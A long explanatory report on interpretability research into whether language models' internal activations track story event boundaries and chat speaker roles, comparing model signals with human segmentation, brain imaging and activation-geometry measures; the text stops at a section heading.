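# Event boundaries and speaker roles in the internal representations of language models

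## What events, speaker roles and activations are

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. It computes a long list of numbers for every piece, and interpretability researchers, who study how such networks work inside, try to find out what those numbers encode. To follow a text, a reader needs some information that no single word carries, such as how a story divides into events or a conversation into the contributions of different speakers. Whether a model's internal numbers reflect these divisions is an empirical question that draws on psychology as well as machine learning, because people decide what counts as an event.

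Here is a very short story with its divisions marked by hand:

> Mara kneaded the dough and put the loaf in the oven. | While it baked she washed the bowl. ‖ An hour later she was waiting for the bus with the warm loaf under her arm. ‖ Her brother opened the door before she could knock.

An event is a stretch of a story that readers treat as one continuing situation, and an event boundary is the point where one event ends and the next begins. The double strokes mark event boundaries. At the one before "An hour later", the time, the place and Mara's goal change. At the one before "Her brother", the place changes again and a new character comes in. The single stroke marks a more doubtful boundary. Washing the bowl is a new action, but it belongs to the same session in the same kitchen, so some readers would mark a boundary there and others would not.

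In a short example chat, the developer instructs the assistant to answer briefly. A user asks what to cook with two eggs and some stale bread, the assistant suggests French toast and asks whether there is any milk, the user says there is half a cup, and the assistant explains how to soak the slices. This chat has five turns, where a turn is an unbroken stretch of text from one speaker, and three speaker roles: system (the developer's instruction), user and assistant. Many products add a tool role for text returned by a search engine or another program. Turns are easy to mark, but they do not coincide with events. A reader might well treat the whole exchange as one event because it concerns one dish, and a user can also change the subject within a single turn.

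### How people divide stories into events

Event segmentation theory, the dominant account of why people see boundaries where they do, goes back to *Event Perception* (Zacks, Speer and colleagues, 2007). It assumes that people constantly predict what they will perceive next, using an event model, which is a working-memory representation of the current situation. While the predictions succeed, the event model stays stable and takes in little of the moment-to-moment input. When they begin to fail, prediction error rises briefly, which causes the event model to reset and take in new input until a new model stabilizes. People experience the stable periods as events and the short updates as boundaries.

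One example is a man washing dishes. While he is scraping plates, an observer can safely expect more scraping, based on the rhythm of his movements, past experience of dishwashing and a guess at his goal. After the last plate, these no longer help, so prediction gets worse and the observer updates.

Zacks and colleagues describe a neural network that Reynolds, Zacks and Braver built along these lines. It received the positions of 18 points on an actor's body and predicted where they would be at the next moment. Its errors were larger at the boundaries between actions than within them, and it formed stable internal states that differed between actions, although it was given no action labels. Language models also learn by predicting what comes next, but the comparison is limited because Reynolds and colleagues built the gate into their network, and standard language models have no such part.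 If a standard language model's internal states follow events, training must have produced that structure.

Psychologists still disagree about what triggers an update to a person's event model. Two candidates are prediction error, the gap between what someone expected and what happened, and prediction uncertainty, a lack of confidence about what will happen next. Uncertainty would let a person start looking for a new event model early. The two tend to rise together. An earlier modelling study by Nguyen and colleagues found that both matched human boundaries and that uncertainty matched them better. *Multiple event segmentation mechanisms in the human brain* then applied those models to brain scans of 45 people watching everyday activities, and linked each signal to some changes in brain activity that the other did not explain. Other findings favour Bayesian surprise, an abrupt shift in what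 a person expects next. *Dynamic data visualizations as events* cites work by Kumar and colleagues in which Bayesian surprise predicted boundaries more robustly than raw surprise at the input. This distinction matters for text because an unusual word can be very surprising without changing the situation.

Experimenters usually find out where people perceive event boundaries by asking them. In Newtson's procedure from 1973, people watch a film and press a button whenever they judge that one event has ended and another has begun. Readers of written stories can mark the boundaries on the page. Panela, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Event segmentation applications in large language model enabled automated recall assessments*, gave 20 readers three excerpts of about 1,500 words each from Trevor Noah's memoir *Born a Crime*. They removed the paragraph breaks, which might have hinted at event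 boundaries, and asked readers to draw a line between two words wherever one event ended and another started. They also told readers that there were no objectively correct answers.

People still tend to choose similar places, and researchers use these shared places, called normative boundaries, as a reference. Segmentation agreement, a measure explained in *PTSD is associated with impaired event processing and memory for everyday events*, scores how closely one person's boundaries match the group's. Some laboratories rely on a few trained raters instead. For *Interactive narratives reveal the personalizing effect of agency on episodic memory*, raters marked shifts of scene, topic, time, action or emotion and discussed them until they agreed. This method produces a single list of boundaries but hides how much the raters initially disagreed.

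Reading times, memory tests and brain imaging suggest that people divide stories into events even when they aren't asked to. Kurby and Zacks (2008), in *Segmentation in the perception and memory of events*, describe an experiment in which a sentence in a story began either "a moment later" or "an hour later". Readers marked a boundary more often at "an hour later". In separate tests without any marking, people read the "hour" sentence more slowly and were worse at recognising objects from before it. In *Human Brain Activity Time-Locked to Narrative Event Boundaries*, people read stories in a scanner and divided them into events only afterwards. Activity in several brain regions had already risen during the first reading at the points they later marked. *Segmentation in Reading and Film Comprehension* (2009) found that boundaries coincide with changes in characters, places, goals and the handling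 of objects, in both texts and films.

Events also nest inside larger events. In an example from Kurby and Zacks, making a sandwich includes taking ingredients out of the refrigerator and assembling them, and assembling includes adding the meat, adding the cheese and spreading the mayonnaise. When people divide the same material twice, once coarsely and once finely, each coarse boundary tends to fall close to a fine one and slightly after it, as expected if large events enclose complete small ones. Boundaries also differ in strength. *Episodes, events, and models* credits Newtson and his colleagues with the view that some are sharp and others fuzzy. Any list of boundaries therefore depends on how finely the reader divides the material. If a model's internal states changed at the single stroke in Mara's story, the change would match a fine-grained reader's boundaries but seem wrong when compared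 with a coarse-grained reader's.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The model turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vector, using both a computation on that vector alone and attention, which brings in information from the vectors of other tokens. An activation is the vector for one token at one layer. It holds 2,048 numbers in one of the two models that *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) examines and 2,816 in the other. The model uses the final layer's activation to compute a probability for every possible next token.

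The models discussed here read from left to right, so attention can bring in information only from earlier tokens. At the word "she" in "An hour later she was waiting", the model can use information about Mara, the dough and the oven, and the activation for "she" can carry some of it. Later tokens can in turn draw on that activation. A whole stretch of tokens could therefore share a component that represents the current situation.

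A language model's activation at one token cannot use information from later tokens. In the sentence "The old man the boat", most people first take "man" for a noun and go back when they reach "the boat". A model can't revise its activation for "man" at that point, so Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) observe in *Priors in Time* that it has to arrive at the right reading in the forward direction. Similarly, a reader with a printed page can look ahead to the bus stop before marking an event boundary after the washed bowl, but a model's activation at "bowl" can at most reflect a guess that the event is ending. Clear evidence of the boundary can appear only at "An hour later" or beyond. Boundaries in the activations should therefore appear a few tokens later than the ones a reader marks.

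### How a chat becomes one stream of tokens

A standard language model continues one string of text, while a chat model continues a list of messages that each have a role (Hugging Face, *Templates for Chat Models*). The chat model also receives a single string, which a chat template builds by joining the messages and inserting role tags, special tokens that mark where a role's text starts or ends. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) uses "role tag" for everything the template strictly requires to open or close a role, which often includes line breaks and the role's name.

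In the format of Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, each message in the conversation about French toast would consist of a marker that opens the user's or assistant's turn, a line break, the text of the message and an end marker. Mistral-7B-Instruct instead uses a pair of instruction markers around each user message, as Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains. Developers have not settled on a standard, and Hugging Face warns that a model performs much worse when its input is in the wrong format.

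That sensitivity comes from training. A base model is a network trained only to predict text. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to follow instructions and hold conversations, normally with one particular template. A base model's training text includes plenty of dialogue from novels, interviews and web forums, so the model may well distinguish speakers by what they say and how they say it, but that text contains few examples of any given template's tags. Comparing the two versions of a model can show whether its activations already separated user and assistant text before chat training.

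### Ways of examining activations

Nobody can read meaning off a list of 2,048 numbers by eye, so researchers start with comparisons. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, whatever their lengths:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Cosine similarity multiplies two vectors entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. It ranges from −1 for opposite directions through 0 for perpendicular ones to 1 for the same direction. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24/25, or 0.96. A component that all vectors share can hide their differences. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a similarity of 0, but adding 10 to every entry raises it to about 0.995. Lubana and colleagues therefore subtract the mean vector before they compare tokens.

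A similarity map is a grid that shows this number for every pair of tokens in a text. If tokens from the same event have similar vectors and tokens from different events do not, the map of Mara's story would show a bright square on the diagonal for each event. The first square would contain smaller ones if the vectors also reflect the finer division. One can measure this pattern by comparing the average similarity of pairs from the same event with that of pairs from different events.

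Projections turn high-dimensional vectors into points that can be plotted. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and plots each vector by its position along these two. UMAP finds each vector's nearest neighbours, then arranges the vectors in two or three dimensions to keep neighbours together as far as possible. Its plots show clusters well, but the distance between two far-apart clusters means little, and the plot depends on the settings.

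A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a label from activations. It multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score for each label. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, for example, the labels are roles such as system, user, assistant and tool. Because an activation contains thousands of numbers, a probe can fit accidents of its training examples, so its accuracy is meaningful only on text it has not seen. A role probe can also learn to detect writing style instead of role, because users and assistants write differently. To avoid this, researchers train role probes on identical text under different role tags.

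A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a small network that rewrites an activation x as a sum of a few learned directions, x ≈ Dz, where the columns of D, the dictionary, are the directions and z states how much of each one to use. Training minimises

‖x − Dz‖² + λR(z)

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, R(z) penalises using many directions at once, and λ sets the balance between the two. The dictionary usually has more directions than the activation has numbers, and researchers hope that each direction will match a concept that a person can name. Standard SAEs encode each token's activation separately, but events and turns last for many tokens. Lubana and colleagues therefore developed Temporal Feature Analysis, which splits an activation into a part recoverable from earlier tokens and a sparse remainder.

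### Decodable, organising and used

These tools support claims of different strength, which are easy to confuse. The weakest is that event or role information is decodable, meaning that a probe can recover it from activations on new text. A stronger, geometric claim is that the information organises the activations, so that how close two vectors lie depends in large part on their events or roles. Similarity maps and projections help test this claim. A third, causal claim is that the model uses the information, so that its output depends on it.

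Speaker role can be perfectly decodable from a model's activations even when it accounts for very little of the variation among them. Suppose each activation has just two numbers. The first ranges from −100 to 100 depending on the topic, and the second is 1 in user text and −1 in assistant text. A probe that uses the second number identifies the role correctly every time, but a similarity map or PCA plot of the same activations shows almost nothing except topic. The model might still depend heavily on role if a later layer multiplies the second number by a large weight.

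Conversely, visible organisation can mislead. The square for Mara's kitchen might appear because "dough", "loaf", "oven" and "baked" are related words that appear close together, in which case the map reflects vocabulary rather than the event. Even a square that follows the event could be a by-product that no later layer uses. To test for use, researchers must change the relevant part of the activations while the model runs, which they call steering, and see whether the output changes as predicted. In the invented case, they would flip the second number during a user's turn and check whether the model continued as if the assistant had been speaking. The size of the change also matters, because a large enough change can disrupt a model's output whatever the altered numbers normally do.

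## How boundaries found by models compare with those marked by people

Researchers can compare a model's event boundaries with normative boundaries, the ones people tend to agree on. The simplest way to get a model's boundaries is to prompt it to mark them.

### Asking a model to mark boundaries

In *Large language models can segment narrative events similarly to humans*, Michelmann, Norman and colleagues (2023) gave transcripts of three stories to GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. The stories were "Pieman", a seven-and-a-half-minute tale told live on stage; "Monkey in the Middle", a 30-minute radio piece; and "Tunnel Under the World", a 25-minute science fiction drama. Without showing the model any examples, they told it to copy each story word for word and start a new line whenever one event ended and another began.

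The human boundaries came from earlier experiments in which people listened to the recordings and pressed a key at each boundary. For "Pieman", 205 people listened to the story twice. Between 30 and 42 people listened to each quarter of "Monkey in the Middle", and 10 listened to "Tunnel Under the World". Michelmann and colleagues took the peaks in the averaged key presses as the consensus.

They compared the lists by Hamming distance, the share of sentence ends where only one list has a boundary. GPT-3 had marked more boundaries than the consensus, so in a second version of the prompt they asked for "long" events.

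| Story | Consensus boundaries | GPT-3 events | Distance | GPT-3 "long" events | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pieman, first hearing | 19 | 23 | 0.255 | 14 | 0.223 |
| Pieman, second hearing | 20 | 23 | 0.245 | 14 | 0.191 |
| Monkey in the Middle | 43 | 88 | 0.250 | 59 | 0.193 |
| Tunnel Under the World | 30 | 139 | 0.264 | 76 | 0.168 |

Shuffling the sentences 100,000 times gave the distances expected by chance. Seven of the eight actual distances were significantly smaller. The exception was the "long" version of "Pieman" on the first hearing (p = 0.069). Some reruns of "Monkey in the Middle" also fell just short of significance.

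Hamming distance is a tricky measure here because a list can score well by leaving boundaries out. The distances for "Pieman" fit a transcript with 94 sentence ends. An empty list would miss all 19 consensus boundaries and score 19/94, or about 0.20, which is better than GPT-3's 0.255. The shuffling test avoids this problem because the shuffled lists contain as many boundaries as the real ones. Assuming 94 sentence ends, GPT-3 hit about nine of the consensus boundaries and missed about ten, while 23 boundaries placed at random would hit four or five.

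The paper claims that GPT-3 came closer to the consensus than individual people did. On the first hearing of "Pieman", the average distance from the consensus was 0.281 for listeners and 0.261 for GPT-3 over repeated runs. On the second hearing the difference was no longer significant (0.252 against 0.246), while for "Monkey in the Middle" it was larger (0.302 against 0.249). Part of the gap probably comes from how many boundaries people marked. One listener marked 86 sentence ends in "Pieman", which guarantees a distance of at least 0.71 from a list of 19. Listeners also had to respond while the recording played, whereas GPT-3's prompt included the sentences that came next.

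Panela and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer models, GPT-4 and Meta's LLaMA 3.0, on the three excerpts from Trevor Noah's memoir that their 20 readers had marked. They ran each model 20 times per excerpt at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. Temperature controls how random a model's output is, and at 0 the runs are nearly identical. To compute their agreement index, they gave each word a 1 if a boundary came just before it and a 0 otherwise, then correlated one reader's list with the average list of a group.

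At temperatures 0 and 0.5, GPT-4 marked about as many boundaries as the readers did, and the readers generally agreed better with GPT-4 than with one another. At temperature 1, GPT-4 marked more boundaries than the readers did (t = 3.93), and agreement fell. LLaMA 3.0 marked more than the readers did at every temperature, and its boundaries matched theirs less well than GPT-4's did.

Panela and colleagues also split the readers at random into two groups of ten, and repeated this 100 times. At the two lower temperatures, a group of readers shared more boundaries with ten GPT-4 runs than with the other ten readers (t of at least 13.58). At temperature 1, the readers matched each other better than they matched GPT-4 (t = 20.78), and they matched each other better than they matched LLaMA in every comparison. These t values overstate the evidence, since all 100 splits reuse the same 20 people.

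In a follow-up, 11 new readers saw GPT-4's boundaries printed on the page alongside control marks in the middle of events. They were confident that GPT-4's marks were boundaries, but their average rating for the control marks was indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.98), so on the whole they did not reject them. Seeing a mark on the page may make readers somewhat more willing to accept it as a boundary, wherever it is placed.

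A good written answer is weak evidence of how a model represents events internally. The model has the whole passage in its context when it copies a sentence, so it can use later events to decide whether to start a new line. It may also rely on surface cues such as "an hour later", or on writers' habit of starting a new paragraph when the scene changes. *Born a Crime* came out in 2016, so the training data could have included its original paragraph breaks. Most importantly, the model marks boundaries because someone asked it to, and its activations during ordinary reading might show no division into events.

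Michelmann and colleagues also examined the probability GPT-3 gave to a line break at each point. The correlation between this probability and the share of listeners pressing the key was 0.31 to 0.36 for "Pieman" but only 0.09 for "Monkey in the Middle". This probability is still a measure of the model's output under instruction.

### Boundaries from surprise

Another approach needs no instruction. It uses the probability that the model gave to each actual token to calculate how unexpected that token was. Fountas, Benfeghoul and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like Episodic Memory for Infinite Context LLMs*, use this in EM-LLM, a system that helps existing models handle very long texts. It cuts the text into blocks, stores them and retrieves the relevant ones when the model needs them. A new block can start at token x_t when

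−log P(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) > μ + γσ

The left side is the token's surprise. On the right, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of surprise over a window of recent tokens, and γ sets how far above that mean the token's surprise must be.

The example below uses invented probabilities for five tokens from Mara's story, around the change from "she washed the bowl" to "An hour later". For simplicity, the recent mean is fixed at 2.0 and the standard deviation at 1.5. The threshold is then 3.5 with γ = 1 and 2.0015 with γ = 0.001.

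| Token | Probability | Surprise (natural log) | Boundary at γ = 1 | Boundary at γ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.5 | 0.69 | no | no |
| bowl | 0.1 | 2.30 | no | yes |
| . | 0.6 | 0.51 | no | no |
| An | 0.005 | 5.30 | yes | yes |
| hour | 0.3 | 1.20 | no | no |

The higher threshold puts one boundary where most readers would, and the lower one adds another before "bowl", in the middle of an action. Fountas and colleagues used γ = 0.001 in their tests on English books. At that setting, the rule alone marks practically every token that is more surprising than the recent average, which divides a story much more finely than readers do.

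Raising γ does not prevent every false boundary. If Mara had washed a harmonica, and the model had given the word "harmonica" a probability of 0.0001, its surprise would be 9.21, well above that of "An", although she would still be standing at the same sink. Fountas and colleagues call their quantity Bayesian surprise, but it is the raw surprise of one token rather than the shift in expectations that Kumar and colleagues measured.

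EM-LLM therefore treats surprising tokens only as candidate boundaries and adjusts them using the model's internal vectors. Each attention head, one of the parallel parts of an attention layer, computes a key for every token, which is a vector that helps determine how strongly later tokens draw on that one. EM-LLM measures how similar the keys are to each other, then, for each pair of neighbouring candidates, moves the later one back to the position that gives the best division. The criteria are modularity, which is high when keys within a block are more alike than chance would predict, and conductance, which is low when little of a block's similarity crosses its edges.

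Fountas and colleagues compared these divisions with human ones on three podcasts of 7 to 30 minutes, using LLaMA 2. Blocks cut at human boundaries had more cohesive keys than random blocks or blocks of equal length. Blocks cut by surprise alone were about as cohesive as the human ones, and refinement made them more cohesive. The surprise-based methods also placed their boundaries closest to the human ones, while the boundaries of unrefined equal-length blocks were farther from the human ones than random boundaries were.

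This is the first evidence in this report that human events correspond to something inside a model, since the keys come from activations and nobody asked the model to find events. The measure shows that keys within a human event are alike, which could be due to shared vocabulary, so it does not directly support Fountas and colleagues' suggestion that surprise matters to people when they perceive events. Refinement also improves the result partly by design, as they acknowledge, because it maximises the kind of cohesion that the comparison measures. If refined blocks are more cohesive than human events, people must be responding to something besides cohesion when they mark events.

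EM-LLM divides text into a single layer of blocks, while people nest small events inside large ones. In a follow-up, *Hierarchical Episodic Memory in LLMs via Multi-Scale Event Organization*, Benfeghoul and colleagues (2025) divided the text separately for individual attention heads and reported patterns consistent with such nesting.

### Uncertainty and changes in the situation

The EM-LLM rule responds to prediction error, but people seem to respond to uncertainty as well. *Multiple event segmentation mechanisms in the human brain* compared the two using films of everyday activities, each of which 30 online viewers had divided into small events. One computer model placed a boundary when the scene differed too much from its prediction. The other placed one when its prediction became uncertain. It estimated this uncertainty by making 32 predictions with random parts of its network switched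 off and measuring how much they varied.

The boundaries from the uncertainty model and the error model each helped predict the viewers' boundaries even after accounting for the other's, and uncertainty contributed more (t = 14.32, against 5.14 for error). Together they explained about 20% of the variance. Human boundary judgements have a reliability of about 0.6, so no model could explain more than about 36% (0.6²) of the variance. The two models therefore explain more than half of the predictable variance, and other causes may explain the rest.

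This result comes from films, so it doesn't carry over directly to text. In a language model, the most convenient measure of uncertainty is entropy, −Σ p log p, summed over all possible next tokens. It is high when many continuations are about equally likely, and it can be computed before the next token appears. After Mara has washed the bowl, entropy may rise at the full stop, one token before the surprise at "An". But entropy probably rises at most full stops, since a new sentence can begin in many ways. Entropy also differs from the uncertainty in the film study, which concerned how reliable the model's knowledge was. Even when that knowledge is reliable, entropy can be high because many continuations are possible.

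Neither signal easily explains predictable boundaries, such as those between the steps of a daily coffee routine. *Event Memory and Narrative Dynamics* (Sariñana, 2026) cites recent experiments in which people divided experience into events even at predictable transitions.

An older idea is that people notice changes in the situation. Kressin Palacios, Arekar and Honey (2025), in *Situational Dimensions that drive Event Boundaries*, tried to predict boundaries from such changes alone. Two raters noted for each sentence of "Tunnel Under the World" whether a new character appeared, the main actor changed, the place or time shifted, someone took up a new goal, or something happened without a reasonable cause in the earlier text. They used definitions the researchers had worked out on another story, "Pieman". The researchers then trained a decision tree, which sorts sentences through a series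 of yes-or-no questions, to link these changes to boundaries in four fifths of "Tunnel Under the World" and predict the boundaries in the remaining fifth. They repeated this for each fifth to get predictions for the whole story.

With the first rater's notes, the tree found 51% of the human boundaries, but only 21% of its predictions were right. It predicted 9.8 boundaries per fifth of the story, while people agreed on 5.4. With the second rater's notes, which left out causes, the tree predicted 4.6 boundaries per fifth and found 36% of the human boundaries. It was right in 30% of these predictions, which is within the range expected by chance. In the best-performing tree, the most useful first question was whether a goal had changed.

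A passage from the story shows where the method works and where it fails. When the hero gets on his bus, place and time both change, and the consensus has a boundary. It has another at the next sentence, which describes the familiar ride, although none of the listed changes occurs there. Then another man climbs aboard, which counts as a change of main actor, but there is no human boundary.

A new scene usually brings new names, places and verbs, so a change in a model's activations at an event boundary may reflect the new vocabulary rather than the new event. A convincing test might use scenes that share vocabulary, or boundaries that introduce few new words.

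All this evidence also rests on rather few human judgements. Michelmann and colleagues, Fountas and colleagues and Kressin Palacios and colleagues all used boundaries from the same small collection of listening experiments, and the consensus for "Tunnel Under the World" comes from just ten people. Some newer work includes no human comparison. Sariñana used OpenAI models and explicit rules about changes in context and focus to divide five autobiographical interviews into 256 events, but no people independently coded the boundaries, so it is unknown whether they would divide the interviews in the same places.

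### Comparing model signals with brain activity

Researchers can also compare a model's boundaries with the brain activity of people who are not marking boundaries by hand. For *Coherence in the brain unfolds across separable temporal regimes* (2025), Staub, Rabe and colleagues scanned one man for more than seven hours while he listened to 13 crime stories in German. They ran the same texts through Meta's large open model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and derived two signals from the model.

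"Shift" is a version of prompted segmentation. They told the model to copy the text and insert a special mark at event boundaries, then recorded the log probability of that mark after each word. "Drift" comes from activations in one late layer. For each new activation h_t, they updated a running average g_t and measured how far it moved:

g_t = ρg_{t−1} + (1 − ρ)h_t

drift_t = ‖g_t − g_{t−1}‖

A larger ρ makes the average remember more of the past.

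The shift signal was tested on a separate 1,256-word story in which nine German speakers had marked event endings. Given one word that at least one rater had marked and one that nobody had, the signal ranked the marked word higher about 94% of the time. Punctuation alone scored 78%, and the signal still scored 86% when only words followed by punctuation were compared. This was an easy test, however, because GPT-4 had written the story on request, with clearly separated events.

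Staub and colleagues fitted a model to the brain data from 12 stories and used it to predict activity during the thirteenth, repeating this until they had tested each story. Shift predicted activity in several auditory and language regions in all 13 stories. Drift was much less consistent. Even in its best region, the left angular gyrus, which helps combine meaning over longer stretches, it predicted activity in only six of 13 stories, though fewer than one would be expected by chance. Staub and colleagues conclude that the brain follows a story through two processes, a slow build-up of context and a rapid update at boundaries.

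The drift signal may not be as slow as that account requires. In the main analysis, ρ was 0.30. If each step is one word, as the description of the procedure suggests, the current word supplies 70% of the running average and the latest three words supply 97%. The results were most consistent at lower values of ρ, between 0.10 and 0.20. Drift may still reflect more than three words, because each activation can carry earlier context through attention, but it mainly measures how much the activations change from one word to the next.

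The shift result has a different weakness, because some of the apparent response to event boundaries could be a response to pauses in the narration. Some of the strongest effects were in the primary auditory cortex, which responds to sound, and narrators tend to pause or change pitch when a scene ends. Shift still predicted activity there after the researchers accounted for punctuation, but they did not model the sound of the voice.

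Finally, all the results come from one 28-year-old listener. Scanning one person for hours gives precise estimates, and the pattern recurs in his brain across the 13 stories. But the results can't show how common the pattern is among other people, or whether it would appear with another language or kind of story.

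## How activations change over the course of a text

If each activation depended only on its own token, a model's activations could reflect vocabulary but not events or speakers. Lubana and colleagues therefore first checked how activations depend on earlier text and position. They took three measurements on Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, using samples from the Pile, a large collection of web pages, books, code and other text.

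For two of the measurements, the researchers also built a stationary surrogate, which is a copy of the data altered so that its statistical behaviour is the same throughout. Any difference between the real data and the surrogate must then come from the structure that the alteration removed.

### Dimension, autocorrelation and context

Intrinsic dimension is, roughly, the number of independent directions needed to describe a set of vectors. Lubana and colleagues took the activations at the same position t in many texts, scaled each one to length 1, and compared every pair of different texts:

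dimension(t) = 1 / (average of cos² over all pairs)

Suppose the activations point equally often along each of k perpendicular directions. Two randomly chosen activations have a squared similarity of 1 if they share a direction, which happens with probability 1/k, and 0 otherwise. The average squared similarity is therefore 1/k, and the formula returns k, the number of directions.

The estimate rose steadily with position. Lubana and colleagues made the surrogate by shuffling the activations within each text, so that every position held a random mixture of early and late tokens. The surrogate's estimate stayed nearly constant. The real curve would also be flat if each activation depended only on its own token and the mix of words was similar at every position. The researchers conclude that activations become "denser" as context builds up, so later ones take more concepts to describe.

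Some of the rise may have another cause. The formula does not subtract the mean vector, so a component shared by all texts lowers the estimate. If that component is strong in the opening tokens and then fades, the estimated dimension will rise even if no concepts are added. The measurement also can't show event boundaries, because they fall at different positions in different texts and averaging would smooth out any sudden steps.

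Autocorrelation measures how similar a sequence is to itself a little earlier. Lubana and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between the activation of the token at position t and those of the tokens 5 to 20 places before it, for positions spread across the text. If the activations were independent, the similarity would be the same at every distance and position, and close to zero after subtracting the mean. Activations in a stationary sequence can be correlated, but the correlation depends only on the distance between tokens. The surrogate for this test uses the average similarity at each distance for every position.

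In the real activations, the similarities varied noticeably with position. The surrogate is flat by construction, so it shows what the real map would look like if position had no effect. The result rules out stationarity but does not show why the similarities change. Distances of 5 to 20 tokens also cover only about a clause or a sentence, which is shorter than many events.

The third measurement is how much of an activation can be rebuilt from the activations before it. Lubana and colleagues projected each activation onto the space spanned by the preceding w activations, which gives the weighted sum of those vectors closest to the original. They then divided the variance of the projections across texts by the variance of the original activations. A context of 500 tokens explained up to 80% of the variance.

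Independent tokens would still score above zero on this measure. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so 500 random vectors would explain on average about 22% (500/2,304) of the variance. For Llama-3.1-8B, with 4,096 dimensions, they would explain about 12%. Even with independent tokens, the figure would be higher if the activations varied mostly along a few hundred directions. Repeated words also raise the score. The word "the" appears many times in 500 tokens of English, and the activations at its earlier occurrences may be enough to reconstruct much of the activation at the next one.

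The 80% figure is thus an upper limit on how much linear structure an activation shares with its context, and only some of that structure can reflect the situation in a story. It still motivated Lubana and colleagues' method for separating the predictable part of an activation from the rest.

### Temporal straightening

The activations at one layer can also be treated as points on a path, joined in reading order. If the path is fairly straight, its last step is a good guide to the next one. Researchers first explored this idea in vision. In 2019, Hénaff and colleagues found that people's visual systems represent natural videos along straighter paths than the raw images follow, an effect they called straightening.

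To measure it in a language model, let x_k be the activation for token k. The step from one token to the next, and the angle between two successive steps, are

v_k = x_{k+1} − x_k

c_k = arccos[(v_{k+1} · v_k) / (‖v_{k+1}‖ ‖v_k‖)]

This angle is called the curvature. A path through (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0) has a curvature of 0°. If the third point is (1, 1) instead, the curvature is 90°, and if the path returns to (0, 0), it is 180°.

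If the tokens' vectors were independent, the angle between successive steps would be about 120° rather than 90°, because the first step adds the middle token's vector and the second subtracts it. For vectors with mean zero and an average squared length of s, each step has an average squared length of 2s, and the dot product of two successive steps averages −s. Their cosine is therefore about −1/2.

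In 2023, Hosseini and Fedorenko reported that curvature in language models starts near chance level in the early layers and falls to a minimum in the middle ones, particularly for predictable text. King, Fedorenko and Hosseini (2026), in *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, found the same profile in two older open models, GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B. In GPT-2 XL, curvature was lowest around layer 23 of 48. Pythia acquired this profile during training, as versions saved early in training had high curvature in all layers.

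People may update their event models when they become less sure what comes next, so a link between curvature and uncertainty would be relevant to events. King and colleagues averaged the curvature over a few recent tokens and used it to predict entropy, the spread of the model's next-token probabilities. The correlation reached only about 0.15, so curvature accounted for about 2% of the variation in entropy. They also made small changes to activations in the middle layers. Curvature and entropy shifted together when these changes lay within the plane of the two latest steps, but not when they were in arbitrary directions. Curvature therefore seems somewhat related to the model's uncertainty, but it is a poor guide to how uncertain the model is at a particular token, let alone to whether an event has ended.

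In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) extended the work to a larger model, Gemma-2-27B, and to longer inputs. They defined straightening as the curvature in the first layer minus the curvature in a later one. On 600 narrative passages, straightening peaked between layers 15 and 25 and was much weaker when they shuffled each passage's tokens. Shuffling keeps the vocabulary, so the effect depends on word order.

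For their longest inputs, they placed 36 common words on a six-by-six grid and generated text by walking at random between neighbouring words, which might produce "apple bird milk house". After a long walk, the model gave higher scores to neighbouring words than to other words. The activations for a new five-word walk also followed a straighter path as the preceding context grew from 64 to 1,024 tokens.

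Longer contexts also reduced the number of dimensions that these short paths occupied. Lubana and colleagues found a rise in dimension, but they compared one position across many texts, whereas Hosseini and colleagues looked at seven consecutive tokens within a text. Both results can hold, because as context builds up, different texts can spread out in more directions while each text's own path occupies fewer dimensions.

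Hosseini and colleagues also gave the model lists of questions and answers, such as "Q: Latvia" followed by "A: Riga". As the number of examples grew, the path of its activations became steadily straighter over the fixed formatting between question and answer. In the country and capital task, the path became less straight over the question after the first example and did not change significantly over the answer (p = 0.72). These lists resemble a chat with very regular turns, so a difference in straightness between user and assistant text could come from the repeated format, even if the model did not represent who was speaking.

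### What happens at the end of a sentence

Most of this work averages curvature over a passage, which hides any change at a particular place. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (He, Homan and Hinzen, 2026) instead aligns the activations of Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, around the sentence endings in a collection of written stories. The model processed each story as one continuous text.

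The path of activations bent more just before the end of a sentence, then was straightest at the last word. Local intrinsic dimension, estimated from each word's 100 nearest neighbours in the same story, also peaked at the last word. The largest change in activation from one word to the next came between that word and the first word of the new sentence. A sentence boundary thus appears as a short sequence of changes, and a method that used only the largest jump would tend to place the boundary correctly, between the two sentences.

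He and colleagues then asked whether gradual changes could account for these effects. For every word, they calculated how many grammatical relations were still open, how difficult it was to complete the ones that ended there, and how much the word differed in meaning from the four before it. They used these three numbers to predict each measurement, then added a yes-or-no label for whether the word ended a sentence. The label considerably improved the predictions of curvature and local dimension, but added little for the size of the jump between words or for surprisal at the model's output. The shape of the path therefore reflects something about sentence endings that these gradual measures do not capture.

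Punctuation could partly explain this. He and colleagues averaged the activations of all tokens in a word, including any attached punctuation, so the vector for a sentence's last word usually includes a full stop. Averaging alone can make a path look straighter. In the earlier example with independent tokens, replacing the middle point with the average of two independent vectors lowers the expected angle from 120° to about 109°. Averaging also affects other words that the tokenizer splits or that carry a comma, but it affects the last word of nearly every sentence.

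Sentence boundaries also far outnumber event boundaries, by about five to one in "Pieman". A useful next test would compare sentence endings where people mark a new event with those where they do not. Both would have a full stop, so punctuation could not explain any difference.

### Following a story sentence by sentence

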